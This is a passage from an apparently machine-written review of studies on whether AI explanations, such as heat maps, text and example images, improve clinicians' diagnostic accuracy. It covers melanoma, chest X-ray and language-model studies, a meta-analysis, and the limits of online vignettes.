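The study shows that explanations revealing a model's bias gave little protection. It did not measure how much more harm misleading explanations would do, because it did not include a biased model whose map reassuringly highlighted the lungs.

### Dermatologists who did better with explanations

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reported a benefit from explanations in skin-cancer diagnosis. In the study, 76 dermatologists were asked to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified photographs. They first saw the AI's diagnosis alone. In a later phase, they judged the same images with an explanation that named a feature dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked where it appeared. Balanced accuracy (the average of the shares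 of melanomas and moles identified correctly) rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent (p = 0.013). It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

The comparison with advice alone is a strength, but the order of the phases is a serious weakness. Everyone saw the explanations second, so the gain may partly come from seeing the same images twice. Chanda and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, citing studies in which physicians were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. But dermatologists could benefit from practice at the task even if they didn't remember a particular mole. A control group that saw the AI's diagnosis alone in both phases would have shown how much of the gain came from the explanations.

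Greater agreement with the AI could also explain part of the gain. In the 753 cases in the eye-tracking analysis, dermatologists disagreed with the AI 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The researchers drew the 16 images from a test set on which the AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5 percent, so following it more often would tend to improve results even for someone who couldn't tell when it was wrong.

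The researchers had trained the AI partly on dermatologists' own explanations, and they showed participants only the explanation in which it was most confident. These differences from ordinary heat maps may matter. In the group's earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), participants saw every explanation, including low-confidence ones, and the gain in accuracy was not significant. The later study also used a more accurate AI and asked participants fewer questions, so showing a single explanation is only one possible reason for the better result.

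*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) also found that results depended on the format of the explanation. Radiologists rated how likely lung nodules were to be malignant. Seeing scores for the nodule's attributes made little difference, but they performed best when they also saw example images illustrating those attributes. These explanations could also lead radiologists to accept a wrong prediction.

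### Explanations from language models

In a skin-disease study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Xu and colleagues tested explanations written by language models for individual patients against other formats. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, participants received a prediction with its confidence level, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a plain-language explanation.

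Digital Health Insights reports that the written explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the prediction alone did. The explanations did make physicians' confidence better calibrated, which is useful if it leads an uncertain doctor to refer a patient to a specialist. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that lay participants showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

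*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a much larger gain, but from a different comparison. 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's answers and cited sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Because the physicians had no AI help at first, the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the sources rather than the answers.

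The reliance measures are more informative. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted correct advice 64.3 percent of the time, and those who were initially right switched to wrong advice 35.4 percent of the time. By these measures, they were considerably better at telling good advice from bad than the crowd workers who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues. But giving up a correct answer in more than a third of such cases is worrying in medicine. The 35.4 percent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 22 to 49 percent.

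Across the 736 answers, about 110 changes were beneficial and about 22 were harmful, a ratio of almost five to one. A hospital might accept this trade-off if the errors corrected and the errors introduced were equally serious, but the ratio doesn't measure severity.

### Results across studies

The choice of comparison also strongly affects reviews of the evidence. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in medicine and other fields. The results are standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores.

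| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If scores follow a normal curve, a difference of 0.52 means the average person with AI and explanations does better than 70 percent of people without help, while a difference of 0.09 means they do better than only 54 percent of people with AI alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's advice. Haag found larger effects in studies with a higher risk of bias, so even 0.09 may be too high.

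The gain reported by Chanda and colleagues is about 0.24 on this scale, judging by the spread of the dermatologists' scores. This is larger than average but still plausible, since Haag found that results varied between studies. The type of explanation did not account for this variation. Feature attributions averaged 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and these differences were not significant.

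Many participants in Haag's analysis were not clinicians, so medical reviews are a useful check. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. These counts weight all studies equally, regardless of size or quality.

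*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent alone to 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and then to 88.5 percent with saliency maps. As in the melanoma study, the explanations came last, so practice would have tended to make them look better, but the gain from adding them was still small and not significant.

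### Liking an explanation and deciding well with it

The chest X-ray experiment compares preference and performance most directly, because the same people used all four displays and then ranked them. The accuracy column below covers only cases with convincing or revealing explanations. Its figures are calculated from the accuracy the paper gives for text and the differences between displays.

| Display | Average rank (1 is best) | Accuracy when the explanation fitted the advice | Time per image |
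|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 77.3% | 36.0 s |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 79.1% | 39.6 s |
| Text | 1.85 | 76.5% | 42.8 s |
| Text and saliency map | 2.05 | 83.6% | 43.1 s |

Participants were least accurate with text alone in these cases but ranked it best on average, so a workshop that chose a display by average rank would have chosen it. They ranked saliency maps last, even though they caught more of the AI's errors with them than with text alone. They also estimated that the AI was 17 percent less accurate with saliency maps than with text, although its accuracy was the same with both.

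Preferences did, however, contain some information about performance. The combination came a close second and received slightly more first-place votes than text. In individual cases, participants also tended to rate an explanation as more useful when they went on to answer correctly.

In other studies, clinicians responded well to explanations, but their decisions did not clearly improve. In the 2023 melanoma experiment, explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a similar result for the diagnosis of genetic syndromes from photographs. Participants found the AI and its explanations useful, especially when these agreed with their own reasoning, but the effect on diagnostic performance was limited.

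The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. Developers can't assume that a doctor who criticises a system in a workshop will be careful when using it.

Some studies collect only opinions, and the way they prepare explanations can make approval more likely. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians to assess explanations of diagnoses for patients who had lost consciousness. The software identified the two features that most influenced the model. If medical experts had not listed one of them as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential feature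 from the list. The explanation then makes more sense to a neurologist, but it leaves out features that might reveal a faulty model.

### What online vignettes leave out

Participants in an online study usually see one case at a time, with no patient waiting. Kayser and colleagues offered to double the pay of the top 20 percent, which encourages care but is a poor substitute for being responsible for a missed pneumonia. Clinicians at work might check the AI more carefully because the consequences are real, or less carefully because they are busy. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation in a face-matching task.

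Explanations also take time to read. In the chest X-ray study, text and a map together added about seven seconds per image. Someone reading 100 X-rays a day would need another 12 minutes, and might skip the explanations instead. *Co-Defining Transparency* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI easier than accepting its answer blindly. A heat map that takes five seconds to check in a quiet survey may not make checking the easier option on a crowded ward.

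Vignettes also leave out information that could expose an error. The dermatologists judging melanomas had no patient records and couldn't ask whether a mole had changed or compare it with others on the same person. With less evidence of their own, participants may depend more on the AI than they would in a clinic.

The mix of cases is often unrealistic too. Half the lesions in the melanoma study were melanomas, but most lesions seen in a clinic are harmless. Suppose an explanation raises the share of melanomas that doctors detect from 80 to 85 percent, but lowers the share of harmless moles they correctly recognise from 80 to 79 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, rises by two points. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20 have melanoma, doctors would find one more cancer and raise about ten more false alarms. That may well be worthwhile, but readers can't work out the number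 of extra false alarms per extra cancer found from the two-point gain alone.

Repeated use could change the results in either direction. Jabbour's participants saw only six AI predictions, too few to learn that a model was unreliable for patients over 80. After several months and some follow-up diagnoses, clinicians might notice the pattern, but they might also stop looking at the heat maps. Participants in the chest X-ray study became faster within their one-hour session, slowing briefly each time they saw a new display.

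A simulation can include some of the clinical work that a survey leaves out. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis. They examined a mannequin, reviewed the patient's data and prescribed the next hour's fluids and blood-pressure drugs, while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. Because no real patient was at risk, the researchers could include some unsafe recommendations in the AI's advice. Such a session still can't show what physicians would do after using the system every day for months.

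Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, recommend trials at several hospitals, built into clinicians' normal work and focused on safety and errors. Their meta-analysis could combine only three estimates of how language models affected clinicians' time. On average, clinicians took 0.4 minutes longer with the models, with a 95 percent interval from about four minutes less to five minutes more.
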